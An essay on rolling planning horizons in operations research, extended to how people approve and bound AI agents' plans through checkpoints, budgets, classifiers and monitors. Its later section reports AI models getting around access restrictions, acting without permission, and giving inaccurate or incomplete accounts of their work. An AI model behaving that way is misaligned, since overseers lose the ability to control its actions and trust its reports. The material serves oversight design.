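Wagner and Whitin (1958), in *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model*, showed that such points can exist. In their model, demand for one product varies, but the planner knows it in advance and has to meet it on time. Wagner (2004), in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*, explains the simplest case of their planning-horizon theorem with a 50-period example. Suppose a planner considers only periods 1 to 5 and finds that the cheapest plan includes an order in period 5. The plan for periods 1 to 4 is then part of a cheapest plan for all 50 periods, whatever the demand in periods 6 to 50.

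The theorem depends on two facts. The first is that at least one of the cheapest plans has each order arrive just as the stock runs out. If stock were left over when a new order arrived, the planner could have made the earlier order smaller and the new one larger, and saved the cost of holding the leftover stock. Each order in such a plan therefore covers a whole number of periods.

The second is that later demand can only strengthen the case for ordering in period 5. Units for period 6 cost less to hold if they arrive in period 5 than in period 3. As the planner adds periods to the problem, period 5 remains a good place to start afresh, so later demand doesn't affect the orders before it.

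### An ordering example

Suppose demand is 60 units in every period, each order costs 100, and holding a unit for one period costs 1. An order that covers one period costs 100. An order that covers two periods costs 160, or 80 a period, because 60 units are held for one period. An order that covers three costs 100 + 60 + 120 = 280, or about 93 a period. The factory should therefore order for two periods at a time.

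Suppose a planner doesn't know this and uses a rolling schedule. Each period, the planner finds the cheapest plan for the window and carries out only its first step.

| Window | Cheapest plan | Cost over the window | Long-run cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | One order for two periods | 160 | 80 |
| 3 periods | Two then one, or one then two | 260 | 80 or 100 |
| 4 periods | Two then two | 320 | 80 |
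| 5 periods | Two orders for two periods and one for one, in any sequence | 420 | 80 or 100 |

With a three-period window, ordering for two periods and then one costs the same as ordering for one and then two. If the planner always chooses the second plan, the first order covers a single period. The same tie recurs in the next period, so the planner orders every period, at a cost of 100 instead of the 80 it would have cost to look only two periods ahead.

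The plan also changes every period, even though demand is constant. The planner schedules an order of 120 units for the next period, then cuts it to 60 units when that period arrives.

The three-period window does contain enough information to find the best first order. One of the tied plans places an order in period 3, the last period in the window, so the theorem guarantees that its orders for the first two periods are optimal whatever demand follows. Ordering 120 units now is best whether demand in period 4 is zero or 1,000. The two-period planner has no such guarantee. If demand in period 3 were only 10 units, a single order for all three periods would cost 180, and the two-period planner would have ordered too little.

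A small change in demand can break the tie and make the result worse. Suppose demand starts at 60 and falls by one unit each period. Over three periods, ordering for one and then two costs 258, while ordering for two and then one costs 259, so a planner with a three-period window strictly prefers the smaller first order. Over the first eight periods, this planner pays 800. A planner with a four-period window orders for two periods each time and pays 624.

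Ties also occur in more realistic models. *Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a simulated factory for comparing planning methods. In one case, storage is free and the factory has to ship 40 monitors. The rolling planner shipped all 40 on time with or without advance notice, but it earned 1,768 without the notice and 1,719 with it. *Factory-simulator* attributes this difference to how the planner chose among equally good plans. When storage cost money, advance notice raised the same planner's on-time shipments from 24 monitors to 28 and its profit from 919 to 1,131.

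### Making the end of the window less awkward

The three-period planner in the example errs by planning as if the business ended after period 3. An order in period 3 seems to cost 100 for one period's supply, although it could also supply period 4. A method that finds the exact optimum over the window can therefore do worse on a rolling schedule than a simpler, approximate rule, as Wagner notes when discussing later research on his own model.

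*Improved Rolling Schedules for the Dynamic Single-Level Lot-Sizing Problem* proposes correcting this by counting only part of an order's fixed cost when the order would also serve periods beyond the window. Suppose the planner in the example counts 80 instead of 100 for an order in the last period. Ordering for two periods and then one appears to cost 240, while ordering for one and then two still costs 260, so the planner makes the right first order. In the paper's tests, exact planning with this correction did at least as well as the well-known simple rules, and the length of the window made fairly little difference.

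Ending the window at an awkward point is probably a problem mainly when costs come in lumps, such as a fixed charge per order. In *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules*, Baker and Peterson (1979) analysed a model with quadratic costs, which rise smoothly with the square of a quantity. In that model, a longer window always gave better results. They also found that setting conditions for the end of the window, such as how much stock should remain, can help greatly.

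### How far ahead is far enough

Kenneth Baker reported early experiments on planning length in *An experimental study of the effectiveness of rolling schedules in production planning* (1977). According to Lin, Krajewski and colleagues in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling systems* (1994), this study and two later ones all assumed that the factory knew future demand and replanned every period, and concluded that the right window for a product depends on its cost structure. In the ordering example, if each order cost 400 instead of 100, the factory should order for four periods at a time, so a four-period window would cover only one order instead of two.

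It therefore makes sense to measure a factory's window in order cycles, meaning the usual time from one order to the next. *Multiple level production planning in rolling horizon assembly environments* did this for nine planning rules and products with several levels of parts. Demand was again known. For most of the rules, rolling schedules cost essentially the same as fixed ones once the window covered at least two order cycles. The two cheapest rules took account of the window's length, and they also changed their plans less than several rules based only on the near future.

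In *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure for the General Dynamic Lot Sizing Model*, Federgruen and Tzur (1994) randomly generated 435 ordering problems and found the shortest forecast horizon in each. They varied how closely each period's demand and costs followed those of the previous period, from unrelated (0) towards constant (1). The table gives the median results for problems with the widest range of order costs. Each median is based on 15 problems.

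| Link between one period and the next | Forecast horizon | Orders within it | Periods the planner can settle now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 periods | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 13 periods | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 19 periods | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 27 periods | 3 | 12 |

The forecast horizons are short when measured in orders, with a median of two orders in 20 of the 25 main groups of problems and three in the other five. Their length in periods varies a great deal, and a few problems needed about 70. The planner can settle only about half of the periods for which data are needed (last column).

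Steadier conditions required longer forecast horizons. Federgruen and Tzur explain that when demand and costs vary widely, some period soon stands out as a good time to order, perhaps because its order cost is unusually low. When every period looks alike, the planner has to look further ahead to choose between them. The change-rate rule also gives steady work a longer window, but for a different reason, which is that the details of steady work stay true for longer. The planner in these problems knows demand and costs exactly up to the forecast horizon, so the results don't show how far ahead to plan when forecasts are unreliable.

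### Freezing part of the schedule

A factory that recalculates its whole plan every week may keep changing orders that its suppliers and crews are already preparing for. Many factories therefore freeze the first part of the schedule. This resembles the freeze period that DoD requires in a contractor's baseline.

Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, used simulations to measure the cost of freezing part of a schedule, varying the length of the window, the length of the frozen part and the method of freezing. Freezing up to half of the window had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. These results suggest that a factory with a 12-week window could rule out changes to the first six weeks with little increase in cost.

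Freezing by order also worked better than freezing by period in the simulations. Freezing by period protects everything in a fixed span, such as the next three weeks, while freezing by order protects a fixed number of orders, for example the next two, however many weeks they cover. This resembles the difference between calendar windows and event waves, but orders are a weak analogy for milestones because planners learn nothing by reaching the end of an order.

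Freezing the schedule appears to add little cost in this study partly because demand was known in advance. Lin and colleagues write that later researchers extended the work to uncertain demand and found a trade-off between the number of schedule changes and the amount of safety stock. With a frozen schedule, a factory can meet an unexpected order only from stock it already holds.

Lin and colleagues used a cost model with uncertain demand, which they had checked against simulations of 16 manufacturing environments. The model's cost for the best combination of frozen interval and replanning interval was within 1 percent of the simulated cost. They then compared eight environments that differed in product complexity, the size of forecast errors and the cost of changing the schedule, which was ten times higher in half of them. The choice of the two intervals depended mostly on the cost of changes,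 the product's structure and its total lead time, and relatively little on the size of forecast errors.

This gives some indirect support for including the cost of rewriting a task in the change-rate rule, as well as the chance of having to rewrite it. The support is indirect because the comparison was about how much of the schedule to freeze and how often to replan, and a factory could change either without changing its window.

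Lin and colleagues also derive a minimum length for the whole plan, including the frozen part:

minimum plan length = replanning interval + the longer of the frozen interval and the total lead time

The simpler of their two products has a total lead time of 12 periods and the more complex one 21. If the factory replans every three periods and freezes no more than the lead time, it has to plan 15 periods ahead for the first product and 24 for the second to avoid rushing an order in every planning cycle. This is the lead-time condition for projects, W ≥ L + R + A, with immediate approval. The longest lead time sets the window in this formula because the factory orders every part, even the slow ones, through the same rolling plan.

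Studies have reached different conclusions about how often to replan. Lin and colleagues report that *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems under demand uncertainty* (Zhao and Lee, 1993) found that less frequent replanning improved performance. Lin and colleagues themselves found that the effect depends on the situation, and that a long frozen interval with frequent replanning may be cheapest even when changes are expensive. *Impact of forecast horizon on replanning frequencies* (1998) modelled a paint company with known demand and a three-month window. In its preliminary results, replanning every two months cost less than any other interval tested. If approval had been immediate, the company would have needed to look ahead at least one month.

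### When the forecasts are wrong

A longer window includes more distant forecasts, which are usually less accurate. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) examines this effect in schedules for charging and discharging batteries. It distinguishes the effective planning horizon, which is the furthest point at which information about the future can affect the schedule, from the optimal planning horizon, which is the window that performs best given the errors in the forecasts.

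For every type of battery in the study, greater forecast uncertainty shortened the optimal window. But the physical limits on a battery's flexibility remained a dominant influence on that window even when forecasts were very poor. Projects similarly have one point beyond which later work stops mattering and another beyond which the team's knowledge of it is too poor to use. The paper suggests adjusting the window to current conditions each time the operator replans. *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling of Energy Storage Systems in Smart Grid* (2025) presents a method for finding the shortest adequate window by testing candidates in increasing order, starting at two periods.

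Urban and Russell (1993) found more support for long windows. In their factory simulations, planning past the frozen part of the schedule was worthwhile even when forecast errors were relatively large. The two findings are compatible because a poor forecast can improve today's order if it is roughly right about what comes next, but adding many more poor forecasts would make the order worse.

Short windows can also make a plan unstable. *Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions* (2025), a study of factory planning methods, used a 21-period window for its more complex factory because shorter ones had caused erratic releases of work in preliminary runs. When some parts go into other parts, a factory has to start the lowest-level parts long before the final product is due, so a short window can leave out the demand those parts are needed to meet.

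The best window can also depend on which result the planner cares about. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) simulated a difficult week on two hospital wards with 24 nurses and three robots. A scheduler that planned one day at a time had the smallest total staff shortage. One that planned two days ahead had a larger shortage, but it used less robot energy and left the batteries much fuller. A plan for all seven days, made once and never revised, had the largest shortage. This was one simulated week, and the seven-day plan was both longer than the others and fixed, so its poor result doesn't show that seven-day plans would do badly if the hospital revised them every morning.

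### From factories to projects

Many studies examine rolling schedules, but few concern work that happens only once. Chand, Hsu and Sethi (2002) classified more than 200 papers in *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems*. Most dealt with inventory, production planning, capacity expansion, machine replacement or warehousing.

A badly placed window can cost a factory money in every cycle because the factory repeats its decisions, while a project usually pays for the same mistake once. Suppose the invented instrument team rents a vacuum chamber, which costs $10,000 to install and $4,000 a month. The team needs it from month 8 to month 9 and again from month 10 to month 11. If the window ends at month 9, the team sees only the first use, returns the chamber and later has it installed again, paying $28,000 in total. Keeping it through the idle month would have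 cost $22,000, which is $6,000 less, but the team may never rent a chamber again. The project also has no order cycle, so a result such as "two cycles are enough" can't be converted into months.

The factory models leave out the discovery of new tasks. Their planner knows what the factory makes, what parts it needs and how long they take to arrive, and is uncertain at most about quantities and prices. A project team may not know that a task exists until someone works through the details. Sethi and Sorger come closer to this in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, where they argue that rolling plans are useful largely because forecasting costs money. A project team also pays for information when its engineers spend a week working out the assembly sequence, but it can't know beforehand whether they will find a missing vacuum seal or nothing.

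Limited capacity is another obstacle. Wagner notes that even a simple limit on production makes his model much harder to solve. In 1994, Federgruen and Tzur knew of no exact method for finding forecast horizons under such limits, even for a single product. Projects nearly always have limited capacity. If the same two engineers are needed for the housing in month 8 and for integration in month 14, a change to the later job can affect the earlier one through the work scheduled between them.

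The factory results probably exaggerate the danger of a short window in one respect. The simplest models contain nothing beyond the window, while a project schedule still has planning packages there. These coarse blocks can serve the same purpose as the end-of-window corrections in the factory models. If the schedule showed a planning package for "second vacuum test, months 10 to 11" when the team rented the chamber, the team would have a reason to keep it, even with no detailed tasks for that test.

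The idea of a forecast horizon carries over, at least as a question to ask about each decision. Suppose the invented team is planning its wave at month 3 and has to settle its work up to month 6. It can change its assumptions about the work after month 6 and see whether the plan for those three months changes too.

- If integration moves from month 13 to month 12, the latest date for ordering the detector moves from month 6 to month 5. The near-term plan depends on the date of integration.
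- If the final tests take two months longer, nothing before month 6 changes. The team doesn't yet need to know more about them.

This check is weaker than the theorem, which covers every possible future, because it covers only the changes that the team thinks to try.

Factory research also complicates estimates of how fast plans change. Federgruen and Tzur separate two causes of unstable plans, new data and the extension of the window itself. The ordering example shows the second cause, since the planner rewrote the next order every period although demand stayed at 60. A project's change records mix the two. If a team rewrites month 9 tasks because the new wave has revealed what happens in month 10, the short window caused the change, and shortening it further would lead to more rewriting. The change request should therefore record whether a task changed because the facts changed or because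 the team had planned further ahead.

### The missing experiment on projects

No published study appears to have varied the length of the detailed-planning window in real or simulated projects and measured the effect on cost or duration. The construction simulations varied how well teams prepared, but the teams always looked six weeks ahead.

The closest case is a long investment program. *Bus Fleet Electrification Planning Through Logic-Based Benders Decomposition and Restriction Heuristics* (2025) models Chicago's replacement of its buses with electric ones, whose future prices are uncertain. It compares a plan fixed in the first year with one updated every year, across two scenarios with four possible price paths each. Updating the plan yearly saved about 3.5 percent. In one scenario, this was 77 percent of what a planner with perfect knowledge of prices would have saved, and in the other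 it was 99 percent.

These results support revising a plan over leaving it unchanged, but the study didn't compare window lengths. The bus program is also more predictable than most projects because the model's planners know they will be buying buses in eight years, even though they don't know what a bus will cost.

A direct test would need a simulated project in which some tasks stay hidden until the team plans the work around them in detail. Researchers could run the same project with windows of, say, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, keeping the planning interval and approval time fixed. For each window, they would record the delays from needs found late and the hours spent rewriting tasks. They would also have to choose how many tasks to hide and how often the visible ones change. Without records from real projects to set those two numbers, the best window in the simulation would depend mostly on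 the researchers' guesses.

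## What a person approves when approving an AI plan

A sponsor who approves a year of project work usually has months to change her mind. An AI system that can browse the web, run programs and change files may start on its plan seconds after writing it, so the person in charge has to decide in advance how much of the plan it may carry out.

Suppose the invented instrument team asks an AI system to move 40,000 test records from an old database to a new one. The system proposes six stages: survey the old records, write a conversion program, try it on a copy of 500 records, convert all the records, switch the team to the new database, and delete the old one. It breaks the first four stages into steps. The manager lets it proceed through the end of the trial.

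| | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | Everything the system expects to do | Stages 1 to 6 |
| Detailed part | The work it has broken into steps | Stages 1 to 4 |
| Approval window | The work it may carry out before a person must approve more | Stages 1 to 3 |

The trial ends at a checkpoint, where execution stops until a person or an independent check allows it to continue.

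The approval window corresponds to a project's period of authorized work, and it can be longer or shorter than the detailed part of the plan. In the example it is shorter, so the manager can read how the system would convert all the records without yet allowing it to. An approval window that extends past the detailed part is riskier for an AI system than for a project. Project managers still have to divide authorized work into tasks before anyone starts it, whereas an AI system can write the missing steps and carry them out before anyone reads them.

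A manager who sees six headings and clicks "approve" may think she has agreed only to the plan's general direction. If the system treats her click as permission for all six stages, that permission includes deleting the old database.

### Open agencies

A person can approve a plan only if it exists before the system acts on it. Eric Drexler argues for separating planning from action in what he calls the "open agency" model. He contrasts this with a unitary agent, a single system that makes plans and carries them out, possibly without anyone else being able to read them.

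In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt, and generative models produce several different plans. Other systems criticize and compare the plans to help with the choice. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within limits on time and budget, while separate monitoring guides any revisions. Drexler notes that the same highly capable model could fill any of these roles. He thinks the structure suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which requires coordinating many skills over time. For narrow tasks such as driving a car, he considers a unitary agent efficient and unproblematic.

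Drexler writes that people can often read an AI plan, with caveats, because the agents that carry it out have to be able to interpret it. He suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. He also argues that separate roles and small steps make failures less catastrophic when the methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend are imperfect. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't say how many steps a person should approve at once.

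### What current systems ask a person to approve

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that shows the user its plan before acting. A component called the Orchestrator first asks the user about anything unclear in the request. It then writes a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and work starts only when the user explicitly accepts the plan.

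That acceptance covers every step. As the work proceeds, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the plan still fits the task. If it needs a new plan, it asks the user to approve the new one.

Some actions need separate approval even when they belong to an accepted plan. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks before uploading a file, which is labelled always irreversible, but scrolls down a page without asking. Clicking a button could have almost any effect, so a separate language model judges whether each click needs approval. Users can also list the websites the system may visit, and it must then ask before visiting any other.

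Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that early planning saves effort later, because a run can take hours and correcting a misunderstanding afterwards takes much more work. They had no objective measure of when the system should interrupt its user, so they settled its instructions by trial and error, aiming for as few interruptions as possible.

Magentic-UI separates roles less fully than Drexler's model does, because its Orchestrator writes the plan, directs the work and decides whether the plan has failed. The language model that judges clicks is closer to the independent evaluator in Drexler's model.

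Coding agents, which write and change software, have similar planning modes. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's 2026 documentation for its agent Claude Code, describes a mode in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the software and writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, unless the user has made it possible to skip permission checks.

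The user can approve the same plan in different ways. Under manual approval, the agent asks before each edit. Under "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, though most edits inside the project's folder go ahead without review. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. By default, it also blocks many risky actions, such as releasing software to live users or permanently destroying files that existed before the session.

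Approving a plan in Claude Code changes which kinds of action need permission, and that change stays in effect after the last listed step. A user who wants to see another plan before the agent continues has to switch planning mode back on.

Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, documentation from a data-software company, describes the same sequence for its coding agent. The agent explores without changing files, then presents a plan for approval before it writes code. In its default mode, the agent starts work immediately.

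The approvals in Magentic-UI and Claude Code differ as follows.

| Approval | What it covers | What brings the person back |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI: accept the plan | Every step on the list | A new plan, a question or a request for help |
| Magentic-UI: accept an action | One irreversible act or one new website | The next such act or website |
| Claude Code: approve the plan, review edits manually | Starting work, with each edit still to approve | The next edit |
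| Claude Code: approve the plan, use auto mode | Whatever the classifier and the user's own rules allow | Repeated blocks, or a rule that requires asking |

### Translating the four rules

A calendar window becomes a limit on time, steps or spending. The manager might allow two hours, 200 actions or $40, whichever runs out first. Software can enforce these limits without evaluating the work. Their main weakness, like the calendar window's, is that they can stop the system at an awkward point, such as when it has converted 23,000 of the 40,000 records.

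Under the milestone rule, the system stops after a stage whose result could change the rest of the plan. The trial is a good place to stop because it might reveal that some records use an older format. Halfway through the full conversion is a bad place to stop if nobody would do anything differently as a result. The system should also stop before an irreversible act such as deleting the old database, even if the manager expects to learn nothing, because stopping there gives her a last chance to correct a mistake.

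Under the lead-time rule, a person must approve some commitments well before they take effect. Suppose the IT department needs ten days to check the new database before the team may use it, and the manager takes up to a day to answer a request. If the switch is due on day 15, the system has to ask her to approve the check by day 4 (15 − 10 − 1). She can approve the check on the first day and leave the conversion for later, as the instrument team could order its detector without approving the integration tasks.

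Delayed effects also create a loophole. A system whose approval ends on Friday could set up a job on Thursday that deletes the old database on Sunday. The manager should treat setting up that job as a deletion, no matter when the job runs.

For an AI plan, the change-rate rule means approving a shorter window wherever the plan rests on weak assumptions. If the system has examined all 40,000 records and found a single format, the manager can reasonably approve everything up to the end of the trial. If it has looked at ten records and guessed the rest, she might approve only the survey. To tell these cases apart, she needs a plan that lists its main assumptions and how the system checked each one.

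The manager could combine the rules in one approval:

- Survey the records, write the program, run the trial and stop.
- Spend no more than two hours and $40.
- Read the old database, but change nothing in it.
- Send the request to the IT department today.
- Come back sooner if more than 1 percent of the records don't match the expected format.

### Events that end an approval early

The last line of that approval covers several kinds of event that the manager can't schedule and that can make the approval unsuitable before the system reaches its checkpoint.

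| Event | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs a new permission | Some records are in a folder it can't open | The software that controls access |
| An assumption proves false | 3 percent of the records use an older format | A test written in advance, or the system itself |
| The work exceeds its budget | Spending reaches $40 before the trial | The software that meters spending |
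| The scope grows | The team's reporting tool also needs rewriting | The system itself, or a monitor |
| The system keeps failing | Access controls block several attempts in a row | A counter |
| The next act is irreversible and the plan doesn't list it | The program would overwrite the original files | A check on each action |

OpenAI's guide for developers using GPT-6.2, a family of models it released in November 2026, covers some of the same events. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to stop and ask if the scope changes substantially, if it is blocked or if the user has a decision to make, and to check before destructive or irreversible acts. Otherwise, the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working.

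Instructions like these work only if the model detects the event. Limits on access and spending don't depend on the model's judgment, because other software can apply them. False assumptions are harder to catch, since the system that made an assumption may be the only one able to detect that it is wrong. The manager can reduce this dependence by turning an assumption into a numerical test, such as the 1 percent limit on unexpected records.

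A condition stated in conversation is also less reliable than a setting. If a Claude Code user in auto mode writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the condition, even if the agent judges that the user has already done the review. But the classifier finds the condition by rereading the conversation. Anthropic warns that the condition can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, and recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

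Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. In an unattended run, it still refuses the blocked action, but the agent keeps working under the original approval.

Stopping immediately can also do damage. If spending reaches the limit halfway through the full conversion, the team may be left with two incomplete databases. A better plan would name safe places to stop, such as the end of each batch of 1,000 records. Before starting each batch, the system would check that enough money remained to finish it.

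Not every event has to end the whole approval. If the records turn out to have two formats, the manager has to reconsider the conversion program, but the IT department can keep checking the new database. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide describes a tool for situations like this, which lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question while continuing with anything that doesn't depend on the answer.

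### Cheap detail and fast execution

Rewriting tasks takes work, which is one of the main reasons to keep a project's window short, but this reason hardly applies to an AI system. If the system can rewrite a step in seconds at almost no cost, the benefit of early detail easily outweighs the time and money spent replacing it, so the manager could let the system detail the whole plan at the start.

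Outdated detail can still cause mistakes. Magentic-UI lets users save a plan that worked and run it again, and Mozannar and colleagues give the example of booking a shuttle to work. If the shuttle company has since moved its pick-up point, the system may follow the saved plan and book a ride from the old one.

Detail also takes time to read. Suppose the system writes out all six stages of the database move as 120 steps, 30 of them before the end of the trial, and the manager needs 20 seconds to check each step. Checking everything at the start takes her 40 minutes. If the trial then changes half of the remaining 90 steps, she spends another 15 minutes checking the 45 new ones. If she checks the first 30 steps at the start and the other 90 after the trial, she spends 40 minutes in total and never checks a step that the trial will change.

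So the manager has a reason to keep the approval window short even if the system plans everything in detail. But each extra checkpoint interrupts her, and people may read less carefully as requests pile up. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly to reduce "prompt fatigue".

A project has to pay its crew even when they have no approved tasks, which is one reason projects keep a minimum look-ahead. An AI system can often wait at a checkpoint for an hour at little cost, so its minimum look-ahead can be zero. This removes the main difficulty with milestone windows, which is having to plan past a review before knowing its result. The manager can look at the trial's results before she approves anything that depends on them. Her delay matters only if the work has a deadline or other people are waiting for it.

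Calendar time is a poor measure of what an approval exposes the team to, because the number of actions an AI system takes in an hour can vary widely. A system that takes 20 actions a minute takes 1,200 in an hour, while one that spends the hour waiting for a test to finish might take three. A six-month window would also be meaningless for work that takes an afternoon. In the database example, the manager would learn more from the number of records the system may change, the money it may spend and the other systems it can reach.

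An approval should still have an expiry date, because the world around the system changes at its usual pace. If the manager approves the switch on Friday and the system reaches it on Monday, a colleague may have added records over the weekend.

### When a system goes beyond its approval

These limits work only if the system stays within them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that sometimes did not. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was using it internally on a limited scale. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into technical restrictions, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around them.

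In one evaluation, a model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, while the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to publish theirs. The model spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A time limit of less than an hour might have prevented the breach, but it would also have left the model less time for the work OpenAI wanted from it.

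OpenAI argues that approving sensitive actions one by one is no longer enough for such models, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome the user would have refused. It paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.

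OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include detection rates or how often the monitor stopped legitimate work, although OpenAI was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

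A second case comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which relays a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done.

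Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A manager faces a similar problem when she writes an approval. If she tells a system to stop at every difficulty, it will finish very little, but if she tells it to find a way through, it may treat her limits as another obstacle.

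Better scope control in one version also doesn't guarantee further improvement in the next. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. A team that has gradually approved longer stretches of work for one version should probably return to shorter ones when the developer replaces it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

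Inaccurate reports undermine checkpoints in particular, because a system can stop where the manager told it to and still mislead her about whether it should go on. She needs evidence other than the system's own summary, such as a log of its actions kept by other software.

She can also enforce some limits from outside, by withholding passwords or capping the account that pays for the work. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI did something similar after pausing training of its most capable systems, cutting off their internet access before training resumed. The July case shows that technical restrictions can fail too, so combining them with monitoring is safer. In the database example, the manager could withhold permission to change the old database until after the trial. A separate program could then compare the 500 converted records with the originals before she lets the system convert the rest.

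## How long an AI system should run on one approval

The longest an AI system should run on one approval depends on how reliable it is and how much harm it could do. During a long run, it may build hours of work on an early mistake or do something that nobody can undo. The shortest practical run depends on how much time the manager has for reviews, because shorter runs need more frequent approvals.

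### Reliability

The simplest model assumes that the system is equally likely to go wrong at every point in its work. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it gets 20 steps in a row right only 36 percent of the time, because 0.95^20 = 0.36. Let H be the length of task that the system completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

chance of success = 2^(−t/H)

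To find the longest task that gives a required chance of success, p, the manager solves for t:

t = H × log₂(1/p)

For an 80 percent chance, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the system should work for about a third of H.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of H under the name "50% time horizon" and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a suite, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, and runs each AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agent's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent success. It also reports where the curve crosses 80 percent, so anyone can test the formula.

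On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR has since enlarged the suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that reproduces METR's data as of October 6, 2026, lists both horizons on the newer suite for six models. The third column below shows the 80% horizon that the formula predicts from the second column.

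| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, by the formula | 80% horizon, from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

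The formula's predictions are too high for all six models, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3. The six matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models all attempted the same tasks and the margins of error are wide. For Opus 4.5, METR's range for the 80% horizon is 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the formula's prediction. METR (2026) also cautions that its 80% horizon isn't fully independent of its 50% horizon, since both come from the same two-parameter curve.

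The formula probably fails because tasks differ in ways that their length doesn't capture. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some short tasks evidently require something a model can't do, which makes its success rate on short work lower than the formula predicts.

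By the same reasoning, the formula should underestimate success on long tasks, and figures from real work suggest that it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The formula assumes constant risk, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the rate should have fallen from 46 percent to about 21 percent. In March the rates were 23 and 13 percent, where the formula would have given 5 percent for the longer tasks. However, researchers may be more careful in choosing which long tasks to hand over, which would raise the completion rate for those tasks.

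Shorter windows can reduce how much work a mistake spoils, though they don't make a system more competent. Suppose a job takes four hours and H is also four hours. If the manager checks only at the end and restarts the job each time it fails, the system needs two attempts on average, or eight hours. If she checks every hour and has the system repeat only the failed hour, it gets each hour's work right 84 percent of the time and the job takes about 4.8 hours. This works only if she notices every failure and each retry has a fresh chance of succeeding. If the system always fails at a task, frequent checks only reveal the failure sooner.

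### From a time horizon to a time limit

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, so it can't be used directly as a timer. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed finishes a 49-minute task in about 10 minutes. At that speed, a manager who set Opus 4.5's timer to 49 minutes would be allowing it about four hours of human work, not far short of the task length at which it succeeds only half the time.

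The estimates are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human task times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's 4.9-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

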